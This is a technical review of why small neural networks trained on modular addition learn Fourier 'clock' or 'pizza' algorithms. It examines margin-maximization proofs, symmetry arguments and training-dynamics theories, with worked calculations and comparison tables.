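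Their Theorem 7 states that for an odd prime p and at least 4(p−1) neurons, the largest normalized margin on the full table of p² pairs is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p−1)).

This is about 0.0006 for p = 59, where the theorem needs at least 232 neurons. (The number is small only because the norm of the whole network is fixed at 1.) Every network that reaches this margin has three properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency k. Its three lists of weights are cosines of that frequency and of equal size.
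- The output phase equals the sum of the two input phases, or θu + θv = θw in the paper's notation.
- Every one of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

A network can fit the data without any of this. Morwani and colleagues also describe one that memorizes the table with two neurons for each input pair, or 6,962 neurons for p = 59. Its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. By direct calculation, its normalized margin is about 5.5 times smaller than the maximum, even after its neurons are rescaled to make that margin as large as possible.

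### First the best neurons, then the best combination

The margin is hard to analyze directly because the largest wrong logit depends on all the neurons at once. The proof replaces that logit with the average wrong logit and then averages over all pairs. The result, called the average class-weighted margin, is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons and is never smaller than the true margin.

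For a single neuron, squaring u(a) + v(b) produces u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The two squares depend on only one input each, and their contributions average to zero. The product remains. Written in terms of frequencies, the neuron's contribution is proportional to the sum over k of

U_k · V_k · Z_k · cos(θu + θv − θw),

where U_k, V_k and Z_k are the strengths of frequency k in the three lists, and the phases may differ between frequencies. The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Because each term multiplies three strengths, a neuron does best by concentrating on one frequency. If it divided its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each term would fall to 35% of its former value, and the two together would reach only 71%.

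The second step combines such neurons so that the true margin equals the average. The two are equal when every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers for a pair have the same logit. Morwani and colleagues meet these conditions with eight neurons for each frequency. The wave cos(w(a+b−c)), with w = 2πk/p as before, expands into four products of sines and cosines of a, b and c. Two neurons can form each product, since (x+y)² − (x−y)² = 4xy.

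Adding these waves over all frequencies gives the correct answer a logit of (p−1)/2 and every wrong answer −1/2. The paper gives 0 for the wrong answers, but this does not affect the proof. For p = 59, the values are 29 and −0.5 for every pair, so the network meets both conditions.

### Where the proof favours the clock

In the first, single-neuron step, a neuron's contribution depends on its phases only through θu + θv − θw. The clock and pizza outputs differ in how θu − θv varies across neurons, but θu − θv does not appear in the formula, so this step cannot distinguish between them.

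The table shows the directly calculated effect of combining many quadratic neurons for p = 59. The neurons have equal norm and are spread evenly over all 29 frequencies. The output at each frequency is the average over its neurons.

| Input phases | Average class-weighted margin | Margin when a = b | Margin when a ≠ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.75 | 14.75 | 14.75 |
| Equal | 14.75 | 29.5 | 7.375 |

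Equal phases give the 59 pairs with a = b twice the average margin, but all other pairs get only half. A network's margin is that of its worst pair, so the network with equal phases has half the margin of the one with independent phases.

The reason is visible in the pizza output of a quadratic network:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c)).

The first term on the right is a clock output. The other two peak at c = 2a and c = 2b, so these are the network's strongest wrong answers. For the pair (5, 4), they are 10 and 8. When a = b, both extra terms peak at the correct answer and reinforce it. The extra terms come from the squares u(a)² and v(b)², which vanish in the average and so did not affect the first step.

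Only networks with clock outputs reach the maximum margin. In the last part of their proof, Morwani and colleagues show that in any maximum-margin network, the logits must equal a constant bonus for the correct answer plus a term that is the same for all candidates. The unwanted waves in 2a−c and 2b−c must therefore cancel, and they must do so within each frequency, because neurons of other frequencies produce waves in c of a different frequency. So each frequency must produce a pure clock output, and all frequencies must be equally strong. The paper does not describe its result in terms of clock and pizza, but this conclusion follows from its proof.

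The phases can vary from one maximum-margin network to another. They do not need to be random or independent, as long as the unwanted waves cancel. In the eight-neuron construction, the phase differences are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with two neurons at each value.

### Experiments with the simplified network

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, using plain gradient descent for 40,000 steps. They doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradients become extremely small late in training. With the quadratic activation and a weak L2,3 penalty, the normalized margin rose to the predicted maximum. Almost every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly across all frequencies.

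This is good evidence that gradient descent can find the global optimum in this setting. It also implies that the network's output is very close to a clock's, since a pizza output would have given a margin far below the predicted value.

A second network had ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem does not cover. Its neurons were also spread nearly evenly over the frequencies, but each was less concentrated on a single frequency. The strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared size of a neuron's embedding weights. Even without attention, the theorem's description holds only approximately for ReLU.

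### What changes with ReLU

For a layer of ReLU neurons, ordinary weight decay has the same neutrality that the L2,3 norm has for quadratic ones, because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its squared weight norm by four. But the first step of the proof does not carry over, because the ReLU of a sum does not expand into a few products. A neuron's contribution therefore no longer reduces to a simple formula in the frequencies, and cosines need not be the best weights.

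If the weights are cosines anyway, the comparison between clock and pizza has the same result. Equal and independent phases give practically the same class-weighted margin when averaged over all pairs. By direct calculation for p = 59 with all 29 frequencies, the worst pair under equal phases has about two thirds of the margin that independent phases give. With only the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 of Zhong's Model A, it has at most about a tenth, because some pairs are nearly opposite on two of the three circles.

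Having fewer frequencies strengthens the case for the clock on margin alone. This makes the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues found with ordinary attention harder to explain. Its architecture allowed different phases for a and b, and the pizza output gave it a much smaller margin for logits of a given size. Margin maximization could still explain the network if producing different phases takes enough extra weight, but nobody has calculated how much extra weight a transformer would need.

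### When the architecture ties the phases

No network that adds two embeddings from one shared table can reach the maximum of Theorem 7. Such a network must have u = v in every neuron, so any neuron that the theorem permits would have equal phases for u and v. With only such neurons, pairs with a = b have exactly twice the average class-weighted margin, but a maximum-margin network must have the same class-weighted margin on every pair.

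A tied network can achieve a larger margin than the pizza output does. The two unwanted waves each depend on only one input. A network can cancel them with extra neurons if its embeddings also contain the doubled frequency 2k and a constant. For the quadratic network, direct calculation shows that using about 26% of the weight budget (the sum of cubes) for this cancellation yields an exact clock output with 74% of the theorem's maximum margin, compared with 50% for the pizza output. Other tied networks might achieve an even larger margin.

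*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* constructs a ReLU version of the same idea. The network's first layer receives the sum of the two one-hot vectors, which ties the phases, and uses waves at each frequency and at twice that frequency. With 36p neurons, or 2,124 for p = 59, the network's logits approximate the sum of clock outputs over all frequencies. The paper guarantees a margin for this network but does not show that this margin is the largest possible.

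Margin maximization thus favours a clock-like output even where the phases must match, at least among these quadratic networks. The doubled frequencies even out the output, as the accompanying pizzas did in Yip's main network. The accompanying pizzas had little effect in Model A, where weight decay was much stronger. This contrast fits a theory that applies when weight decay is close to zero, but two networks from different training set-ups are weak evidence.

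### Why the theorem does not carry over to transformers

The transformers of Zhong and colleagues are not homogeneous networks, so even the result of Wei and colleagues does not apply to them. A skip connection lets part of the signal bypass the attention matrices, and that part grows at a different rate from the rest when all the weights grow. Bias terms cause the same problem. In ordinary attention, larger weights also change how the model distributes attention across the tokens.

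A shared embedding matrix also undermines the first step of the proof. That step optimizes each neuron's contribution separately, which is possible in the simplified network because each neuron has its own weights. In a transformer, many neurons use the same circle in the embeddings, and the weights that form the circle count toward the norm only once.

This difference can reverse the prediction about frequencies. The theorem requires all 29 frequencies for p = 59, but trained transformers typically use a handful. In the theorem's norm, a clock network with only the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 would reach about 35% of the maximum margin.

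Suppose instead that a signal passes through three matrices, an embedding, a first layer and an output layer, with ordinary weight decay on all of them. The strength of a frequency is then proportional to the product of its sizes in the three matrices. If the frequency receives a share t of the total squared weight, its strength is proportional to t^(3/2), so dividing the weight among many frequencies lowers their total strength. In a direct calculation with idealized clock outputs, the three frequencies now give a margin about 8% larger than all 29 do. The calculation leaves out attention, but it shows that the number of frequencies in the optimum depends on the norm and the number of layers. It also fits the ReLU experiment of Morwani and colleagues, where the network had no embedding matrix and used all the frequencies.

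The optimizer also matters. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW, which effectively limits the size of the largest single weight (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of the sum of squared weights, according to work cited in *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024). A cosine reaches its full size at only a few inputs, so such a limit could favour flatter waves.

Theorem 7 also defines the margin over all p² input pairs, and its proof relies on the symmetry of the full table. Zhong's and Nanda's groups trained on only part of the table, and a network that maximizes the margin on its training pairs may have a smaller margin on the others.

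Width tests the theory more directly. Wei and colleagues proved that widening a network can never lower its maximum margin, and in Theorem 7 the maximum stays constant from 4(p−1) neurons upwards. For p = 59, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect width to affect the output beyond 232 neurons. Yet in Zhong's sweep of networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons, the wider ones still learned the pizza algorithm at higher attention rates than the narrower ones did. The cause of that shift has to be something the simplified network lacks or something about how training proceeds.

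### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of n numbers modulo p. (The paper calls the number of inputs k.) The activation function becomes the nth power, and the L2,n+1 norm replaces the L2,3 norm. With at least 2^(2n−2) · (p−1) neurons, the maximum margin is

2 · n! / ((2n+2)^((n+1)/2) · (p−1) · p^((n−1)/2)).

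Again, each neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency appears. For n = 2, the width and margin match those of Morwani and colleagues. The required width quadruples with each additional input, although Li and colleagues note that a tighter bound may be possible.

Experiments tested the result on sums of four numbers modulo 47, with exactly the 2,944 neurons that the formula requires. After training, each neuron used almost entirely a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly across the frequencies. Tests with three and five inputs gave similar results.

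Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads to add four numbers modulo 31. The matrices that determine the attention scores showed two-dimensional cosine patterns, which means the scores depend on the inputs through Fourier features. The theorem does not cover attention, so this finding is purely empirical. Attention can multiply when its scores vary in this way, but the patterns do not establish how much that multiplication contributes to the logits. Li and colleagues did not test whether the transformers learned the clock or the pizza algorithm.

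In another experiment, delayed generalization became weaker as the number of inputs grew from two to five. Li and colleagues also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5 to keep the tables similar in size, so either change could be responsible. They acknowledge that their theorem offers intuition for this result but cannot fully explain it.

### Margins and delayed generalization

Mohamadi and colleagues also used margins, but to explain why generalization is delayed. They studied the same two-layer quadratic architecture. Early in training, its weights move so little that the network behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features instead of learning new ones.

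Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a kernel method that treats all relabellings of the numbers alike must see at least a constant fraction of the addition table to generalize well. In the early kernel phase of training, the network can still fit its training pairs perfectly. Weak regularization later moves it out of this phase, and networks with a large margin relative to their largest weight can then generalize from a share of the table that shrinks roughly as p^(−1/3), where p is the modulus.

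This explains why a larger margin should go with better test accuracy. But the clock and pizza algorithms both add every pair correctly, so a guarantee about test accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

The network in the proof of Theorem 7 is a special case of Andrey Gromov's cosine construction for quadratic networks. Gromov claimed that gradient descent finds his construction, but Mohamadi and colleagues report in a footnote that this "did not seem to be the case in our experience". They trained with a small penalty on the largest weight, whereas Morwani and colleagues used an L2,3 penalty and did find cosines. The choice of norm is a plausible reason for the different results, but neither group compared the two penalties.

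*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency. This is consistent with Theorem 7, which requires at least 4(p−1) quadratic neurons, but it means that training on this task does not automatically produce Fourier features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists margin maximization as one of several proposed explanations and describes a precise theory of how the features emerge as an open problem.

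## What the symmetry of the task settles

Addition modulo p has no special starting point. If a increases by s and b by t, the sum increases by s+t, so the shift

(a, b, c) → (a+s, b+t, c+s+t)

takes correct sums to correct sums and wrong ones to wrong ones. With p choices for s and p for t, there are p² such shifts, or 3,481 for p = 59. The margin proof of Morwani and colleagues uses this symmetry when it gives every input pair equal weight, and other explanations of Fourier features start from the symmetry itself. It explains well why sines and cosines suit the task. But a network can use sines and cosines without having the full symmetry in its output.

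### Why waves suit shifts

A neuron's weights for the input a form a list of p values, f(0) to f(p−1). A shift by s replaces f(a) with f(a+s). For a wave of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before,

cos w(a+s) = cos ws · cos wa − sin ws · sin wa.

Shifting a wave gives a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, so a shift never adds another frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this in complex numbers, where a shift by s multiplies the wave by a fixed number.

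Shifts can also separate the frequencies in a mixed pattern. Adding the copies of f shifted one step in each direction, f(a+1) + f(a−1), multiplies the part of f at each frequency by 2 cos w. For p = 7, this factor is 1.25 for k = 1 and −0.45 for k = 2. If f mixes these two frequencies, subtracting 1.25 · f from the sum removes the first and leaves only the second. No combination of shifted copies can split a single frequency, so single frequencies are the smallest units that shifts preserve.

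The symmetry of the task doesn't force a neuron to use only one frequency. The memorizing network that Morwani and colleagues describe treats all pairs alike, so its output has the full symmetry, yet each neuron's weights contain every frequency. In the margin proof, the limit on the size of the weights favours one frequency per neuron. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to training, where the parts of the weights at different frequencies grow almost independently because the statistics of the addition table consist of shifts.

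### Composing rotations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends Nanda's account of modular addition to all finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element has an inverse, such as the numbers modulo p under addition or the permutations of five objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo p, the representation of frequency k assigns each number *a* a 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle *wa*.

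In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply the matrices for a and b, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output weights compare the product with the matrix for each candidate c. The comparison adds up the diagonal entries of the rotation by w(a+b−c), which gives 2 cos w(a+b−c), twice the clock output. According to this account, therefore, every network uses the clock algorithm after the embedding.

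Chughtai and colleagues tested the account on seven groups, training four fully connected networks and four transformers on each. For addition modulo 113, the fully connected networks closely matched the first and last steps of the account. The frequencies each network used accounted for more than 98% of the variance of its embedding and output weights.

The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker. Waves in a+b made up 12% of the variance of the neurons' outputs in the fully connected networks and 17% in the transformers. Direct calculation shows that a ReLU neuron that receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+ψ) has about 11% of its variance in such a wave, whether or not its two phases are equal, so the neurons of a pizza network would give nearly the same figure as those of the fully connected networks. The summary of results for this group also doesn't list how much of the logits' variance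 the clock formula explains, which would help to distinguish the clock's output from the pizza's. The paper came out before Zhong and colleagues described the pizza, so its authors had no reason to look for a factor that depends on a−b.

### Fourier weights from invariance

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, derived Fourier weights from invariance, which means that a network's output stays the same when its input shifts. Their main theorem covers any finite group and networks with complex weights. For shifts modulo p, it makes three assumptions:

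- Shifting the weights of all the neurons does not change the function that the network computes. In the models that the paper considers, this follows from invariance.
- If two sets of weights compute the same function and each neuron's weights have the same overall size in both, then each neuron's weights differ only by a phase (a complex number of size 1).
- No neuron has all its weights equal to zero.

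The first two assumptions together imply that a shift multiplies each neuron's weights by a phase. Only a complex wave of a single frequency behaves this way, so each neuron must have one frequency.

Modular addition doesn't fit the theorem directly, because shifting a changes the answer. Shifts that add s to a and subtract s from b do leave the answer unchanged. Applying the same argument to these shifts gives a neuron whose complex pre-activation is

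u · e^(iwa) + v · e^(−iwb),

where u and v are constants and e^(iθ) is the point at angle θ on the unit circle. By direct calculation, the size of this number depends only on a+b. An activation function that ignores phase would therefore make every neuron a function of the sum.

The output of a real ReLU neuron has no phase to ignore, so it changes when a moves by s and b by −s. A real network can be invariant only as a whole, if the shift exchanges outputs among neurons and leaves their sum unchanged. This is how neurons with independent phases produce the clock output. The version of the theorem for deep networks rules out such exchanges because it requires that, near one point, the later layers combine the neurons' outputs with coefficients that all differ.

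The theorem describes only the first layer and, apart from this condition, does not constrain the later layers. Marchetti and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether attention fits their framework. Their experiments used a training objective that directly rewarded invariance, so the results support the claim that invariance leads to Fourier weights, but not the claim that ordinary training produces invariance.

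### A weak claim and a strong claim

Explanations based on symmetry can support a weak claim, that each neuron's weights stay within one frequency, or a strong claim, that the network's output is unchanged by any of the p² shifts.

The weak claim holds approximately in many trained networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* trained networks on all input pairs, and every neuron ended with a single frequency. But each neuron in the idealized clock and the idealized pizza also has a single frequency, so the weak claim cannot predict which of their two outputs a network will produce.

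The strong claim does separate them. If all p² shifts leave the logits unchanged, then choosing s = −a and t = −b gives

Q(a, b, c) = Q(0, 0, c−a−b).

The logits then depend only on a+b−c. If they also stay the same when a, b and c all change sign, they must be a constant plus a weighted sum of clock outputs.

The pizza output has the extra factor |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. A shift replaces a−b with a−b+s−t, and the factor is 1 only when a = b, so the output can stay the same for every pair only if s = t. For p = 59, a direct count gives:

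| Shifts | Number | Kept by the clock output | Kept by the pizza output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 3,481 | 3,481 | 59 |
| Equal shifts (s = t) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Shifts that keep the sum (t = −s) | 59 | 59 | 1 |

The pizza output is invariant under only one sum-preserving shift, the trivial one s = t = 0. For example, shifting (6, 16) to (11, 11) preserves the sum but raises the pizza factor at frequency 3 from 0.027 to 1. Adding more frequencies doesn't make the output invariant under the other shifts, because a change in the wave in c at one frequency can't be offset by changes at other frequencies.

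Pizza networks also show that a network can have Fourier weights without an invariant output. They don't satisfy the first assumption of the theorem of Marchetti and colleagues, so they don't contradict it, but their circles need a different explanation.

Other symmetries of addition don't distinguish the clock output from the pizza output. Both stay the same when a and b are swapped or when all three numbers change sign.

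*Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) defines the symmetry of the task more narrowly. It shifts both inputs by the same amount, because its framework applies a symmetry to every token in the same way. A pizza output meets that condition exactly.

### Why a trained network need not be symmetric

A symmetric task, learned from random starting weights that favour no number, need not produce a symmetric network. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that if the distribution of starting weights, the training data and the architecture all respect a symmetry, then the distribution of trained networks respects it too. The average of these networks' outputs therefore has the symmetry throughout training, but a single network's output may not. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*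 (2024) proves a similar result for very wide networks and adds that the individual networks will generally lack the symmetry.

The task's symmetry does not determine which frequencies a network uses. Multiplying a, b and c by the same nonzero number m also takes correct sums to correct sums, and turns frequency k into mk. For prime p, some m turns any given frequency into any other, so the task favours none of them. Yet each transformer ends up with only a handful, and any network that uses only some of the frequencies has lost part of the task's symmetry. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows for a two-layer network that the random starting weights determine which frequencies it adopts.

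The same can happen with shifts. When Zhong and colleagues gave a and b separate embeddings, one of their transformers learned a pizza whose correct logits peaked at a nonzero difference a−b. By symmetry, the peak is equally likely to fall at any of the 59 differences. Averaging shifted pizzas with evenly spread peaks gives a clock's output, so the average over networks can look like a clock even if every network learned a pizza.

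When a and b share one embedding table, even the average need not be a clock. Shifting a and b by different amounts would require moving the table's entries by two different amounts at once, so the architecture is symmetric only under equal shifts. If pizza networks of this kind use each frequency equally often, their average correct logit at one frequency is 1 when a = b and 0.63 for every other pair.

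The training data are not perfectly symmetric either, because most shifts move some of the training pairs into the test set.

Ông and Bökman found that a network can learn the task without learning its symmetry. They trained a single attention layer with 32 heads to compute the three pairwise sums of three numbers, modulo 24 or 15. Training on the correct answers alone did not make the layer symmetric, so they added a penalty for asymmetry. With the penalty, the network for modulus 15 became almost exactly symmetric and fit all its training examples, but it got every test example wrong. Symmetry therefore does not ensure that a network has learned the task. However, their standard for symmetry covered all real-valued inputs, not only the one-hot vectors that represent numbers, so a network could fail it and still treat the numbers themselves symmetrically.

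### A defence of the symmetry account

Some trained networks come close to what the strong claim describes. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the two inputs to compose permutations of five objects. The logits were approximately symmetric under separate shifts of each input, which correspond to all p² shifts in modular addition.

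Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the program ran three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. They could not get a useful guarantee from the account of Chughtai and colleagues or from a rival account based on cosets (shifted copies of a subgroup).

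Each set of neurons in these networks has one neuron for every pair of vectors from a small collection. The counterpart in modular addition is a set of neurons that covers every combination of a phase for a and a phase for b. Together, these neurons produce the clock output.

A theoretical argument also supports the strong claim. Averaging a network's logits over all p² shifts gives a fully symmetric output. Its margin on the full table is at least as large as the original network's, because the largest wrong logit of the average cannot exceed the average of the largest wrong logits. For a pizza with one frequency and p = 59, a factor that falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs becomes 0.64 for every pair after averaging. In the simplified network of Morwani and colleagues, including the shifted copies does not increase the norm if there are enough neurons. On this view, the clock is the natural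 output wherever the architecture is symmetric under all p² shifts, and the pizza appears when a shared embedding table limits the symmetry to equal shifts of both inputs.

This version of the symmetry account fits the fully connected networks of Zhong and colleagues that added embeddings from one table or concatenated them. It fits less well for the networks that added embeddings from two separate tables. These behaved much like the networks with a shared table, even though their architecture is symmetric under all p² shifts.

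The symmetry of the task also cannot explain the effect of attention. The transformers in the main experiments all used one shared table, so their architecture respected the same 59 equal shifts at every attention rate and width. The task had the same 3,481 shifts throughout. Yet low attention rates led to pizzas and high ones to clocks, and the boundary moved with width. To account for this, a defender of the symmetry explanation would have to work out how much extra weight a fully symmetric output requires at each attention rate and width, and whether training finds such an output, neither of which the task's symmetry determines.

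## What theories of training dynamics add

The margin and symmetry arguments describe trained networks, and neither explains why a higher attention rate should lead a network to learn the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm. Theories of training dynamics describe how the weights change from their random starting values. They usually assume gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the choice between clock and pizza depends on how the weights change during training, these are the theories that could predict it.

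### The free phase in Gromov's construction

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer quadratic network that adds modulo p. The network has separate weights for a and b. Each neuron has one frequency, phases φ for a and ψ for b, and the output phase φ + ψ. Squaring the neuron's input and multiplying by its output weight produces several waves. With w = 2πk/p as before, three of them matter here:

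½ cos w(a+b−c) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c) + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c) − φ + ψ).

The first wave is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so it adds up. Gromov assumes the phases are random and uniform, which makes the other waves cancel in a wide network. The two waves in 2a−c and 2b−c cancel only if φ − ψ varies from neuron to neuron. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) restates the construction with independently drawn phases, which is enough to make them cancel. If φ = ψ in every neuron, both waves remain and the result is the quadratic pizza output. The clock output therefore depends on an assumption about φ − ψ that a theory of training would have to justify.

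Gromov's trained networks appear to satisfy the assumption, since their output phases were close to φ + ψ, especially with AdamW. He trained them with squared error, and they generalized even without regularization. For p = 97, he also plotted the frequencies in the logit for the answer 6. The trained network had peaks only where a + b = 6, while the hand-built network also had weak peaks elsewhere, including at 2a = 6 and 2b = 6, where a pizza network would have strong ones. Trained networks were also more accurate than hand-built ones of the same width. Gromov attributes this to the optimizer adjusting the phases so that they cancel better than random ones do.

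### Dormant neurons, alignment and growth

*Alternating Gradient Flows* studies how the same kind of network trains from very small starting weights, using squared error on the full table. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Training then alternates between two steps.

In the first step, each dormant neuron separately increases its utility, which measures how well its output matches the network's remaining error. The neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to its size, and its size grows at a rate proportional to its size squared. A small neuron therefore turns towards a direction of high utility long before it grows. The second step begins when a neuron becomes large enough to affect the loss. The active neurons then jointly reduce the loss as far as they can, which changes the remaining error and therefore the dormant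 neurons' utility. The two steps repeat, so the loss curve looks like a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

For modular addition, the paper encodes each number as a shifted copy of a template, a list of p values. One-hot vectors are the special case where the template contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The utility is greatest when a neuron puts all its weight on the template's strongest frequency. The theorem's claim that there are no other local maxima seems to be a mistake. By direct calculation, putting all the weight on any one frequency in the template gives a local maximum, because moving a little weight to another frequency lowers the utility. Neurons at stronger frequencies grow faster, so the network should learn frequencies in decreasing order of strength. For neurons that start at the same size, the minimum waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube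 of the frequency's strength, so a neuron at a frequency half as strong has a minimum wait eight times as long.

The paper tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons and a template made of three cosines, whose frequencies 1, 3 and 5 had strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Gradient descent learned the frequencies in that order and closely followed a numerical run of the theory from the same starting weights. According to the theory's formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The neurons formed one group per frequency, and phases varied within each group.

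In a one-hot template, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no particular order for learning them, and the order depends on the random starting weights. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks with different starting weights learn different frequencies.

For one-hot inputs, alignment requires the sum of the two input phases, φ + ψ, to equal the output phase up to a constant, but φ − ψ can take any value. The second step is more restrictive. The paper proves that six or more neurons of one frequency can reach the lowest loss available to that frequency, and that when they do, their output depends on the inputs only through a + b, which is the clock output. The proof assumes that the whole group becomes active at once, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification.

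Squared error causes this preference. The target depends only on a + b, so the waves in 2a−c and 2b−c count as errors even when the correct answer has the highest logit. By direct calculation, a quadratic pizza output leaves at least a third of a frequency's error. Zhong and colleagues used cross-entropy, which depends only on the gaps between logits. A pizza network can reduce that loss towards zero by enlarging its logits, so training probably favours the clock less strongly in their transformers.

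### Early training does not favour either arrangement

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that while the logits are small, reducing cross-entropy is approximately the same as increasing the average margin. The first step of Morwani's proof uses essentially the same average, and φ − ψ drops out there. Early training should therefore favor neither clock nor pizza phases.

A short calculation confirms this for separate weights. Let U, V and Z be a neuron's strengths for a, b and c at one frequency, and let D be φ + ψ minus the output phase. During the early stage, the neuron climbs the function UVZ cos D. Up to a common constant, the phases change at the rates

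φ: −(VZ/U) sin D

ψ: −(UZ/V) sin D.

If U = V, φ and ψ change at the same rate, so φ − ψ stays constant. If U and V differ at the start, U² − V² stays constant, so the relative difference between U and V shrinks as both grow. Training does not drive φ and ψ toward each other in either case.

Shifting φ and ψ by any two angles, and the output phase by their sum, leaves D and all the rates unchanged. So phases that start uniform and independent stay that way while the neurons align. This explains the independent phases that *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reported. With enough neurons, such a network has a clock output from the start, even if the loss does not favor one. In a small network the random phases do not cancel completely, and the later, joint stage of training has to correct them.

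The product UVZ also makes the problem a form of tensor decomposition, which splits a three-way table of numbers into simple products. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies gradient flow for an abstract version of that problem and gives modular addition as its main motivation.

### Competition between frequencies when the phases match

The network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses a single list of input weights for both numbers, so φ = ψ by design. The theory tracks three quantities for each frequency in a neuron, the input strength α, the output strength β and the misalignment D, which is now 2φ minus the output phase. For a quadratic network with small starting weights, trained on the full table with cross-entropy, they change at the rates

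α: 2pαβ cos D

β: pα² cos D

D: −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the separate phases require a plus.) Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger strengths speed up alignment. If α and β start equal, sin D falls to one fourteenth of its starting value by the time β has doubled, so the phases settle while the neuron is still small.

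Each frequency in a neuron follows these equations independently of the others. The paper calls this a lottery, in which a frequency's ticket is its starting strengths and misalignment. It proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment wins.

The lottery explains why each neuron ends with one frequency but not why a transformer keeps only a handful. Each neuron's frequency is selected separately, so a wide network should keep all the frequencies, as the paper's own network did. Transformer neurons share an embedding table, which makes frequencies compete across the whole network, and the proof does not account for this competition.

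For the quadratic network with all frequencies present, the paper derives the complete output, including the pizza's extra peaks at 2a and 2b. This thoroughly explains how a pizza output arises, but the network's shared weights had already ruled out independent phases.

The paper also divides delayed generalization into three stages, based on a run trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. The network first memorizes the training pairs. Because it treats a and b identically, it also gets the swapped versions of those pairs right, but it fails on the rest. Next, the dominant frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly perfects the solution. The phases for a and b match throughout, so these stages describe when the network generalizes, not which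 algorithm it learns.

### Constant attention with a single circle

*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) studies a model closer to Zhong's constant-attention transformer. The model adds two embeddings from a shared table and passes the sum to 32 ReLU neurons. It has no skip connection, and each embedding has only two dimensions, enough for one circle. For p = 17, the embeddings formed either circles or grids. Across four strengths of weight decay, between 0 and 18 of 100 runs produced circles. The networks with circular embeddings used the pizza algorithm, with answer regions shaped like slices that meet at the centre.

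Muşat explains the two shapes by forces between pairs of numbers. The clustering force pulls the summed embeddings of two pairs together if the pairs have the same answer and pushes them apart otherwise. The alignment force acts along lines through the centre. It arises because weight decay keeps the neurons' biases small, so a neuron distinguishes sums mainly by their direction. In a simulation with particles in place of embeddings, raising the alignment force from 1 to 2 increased the number of circles from 17 to 56 out of 100.

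Muşat's force formulas are informed guesses that reproduce the shapes but are not derived from the training equations. They suggest why weight decay might favour circles when attention is constant, but they cannot explain a choice between clock and pizza, because adding embeddings from one table again forces the phases to match.

| Work | Network | Loss | Phases for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | quadratic, separate weights | squared error | random by assumption |
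| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | quadratic, separate weights | squared error | only their sum fixed by alignment |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | quadratic in the main proofs, shared weights | cross-entropy | equal by design |
| Muşat | ReLU, constant attention, shared table | cross-entropy | equal by design |

None of these models includes learned attention. *Alternating Gradient Flows* does analyze an attention model, but its task is linear regression from examples in the input. That model has linear attention and no layer of neurons, so it has no competition between attention and a ReLU layer.

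The four models also don't explain why training aligned the two embedding tables in Zhong's model α′. If the calculation for separate weights applied to α′, the model's phases would have stayed independent. They probably didn't because all the neurons share the embedding tables. A natural next step would be to add shared embedding tables to the quadratic network and see whether training aligns the two circles.

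### Pizza patterns early in training

A theory of training should also reproduce two patterns that Zhong and colleagues observed. A pizza-like pattern faded during training in a transformer with ordinary attention, and with constant attention, accompanying pizzas appeared early but later mattered less. The paper shows only one training run for each, so it is unclear how common either pattern is.

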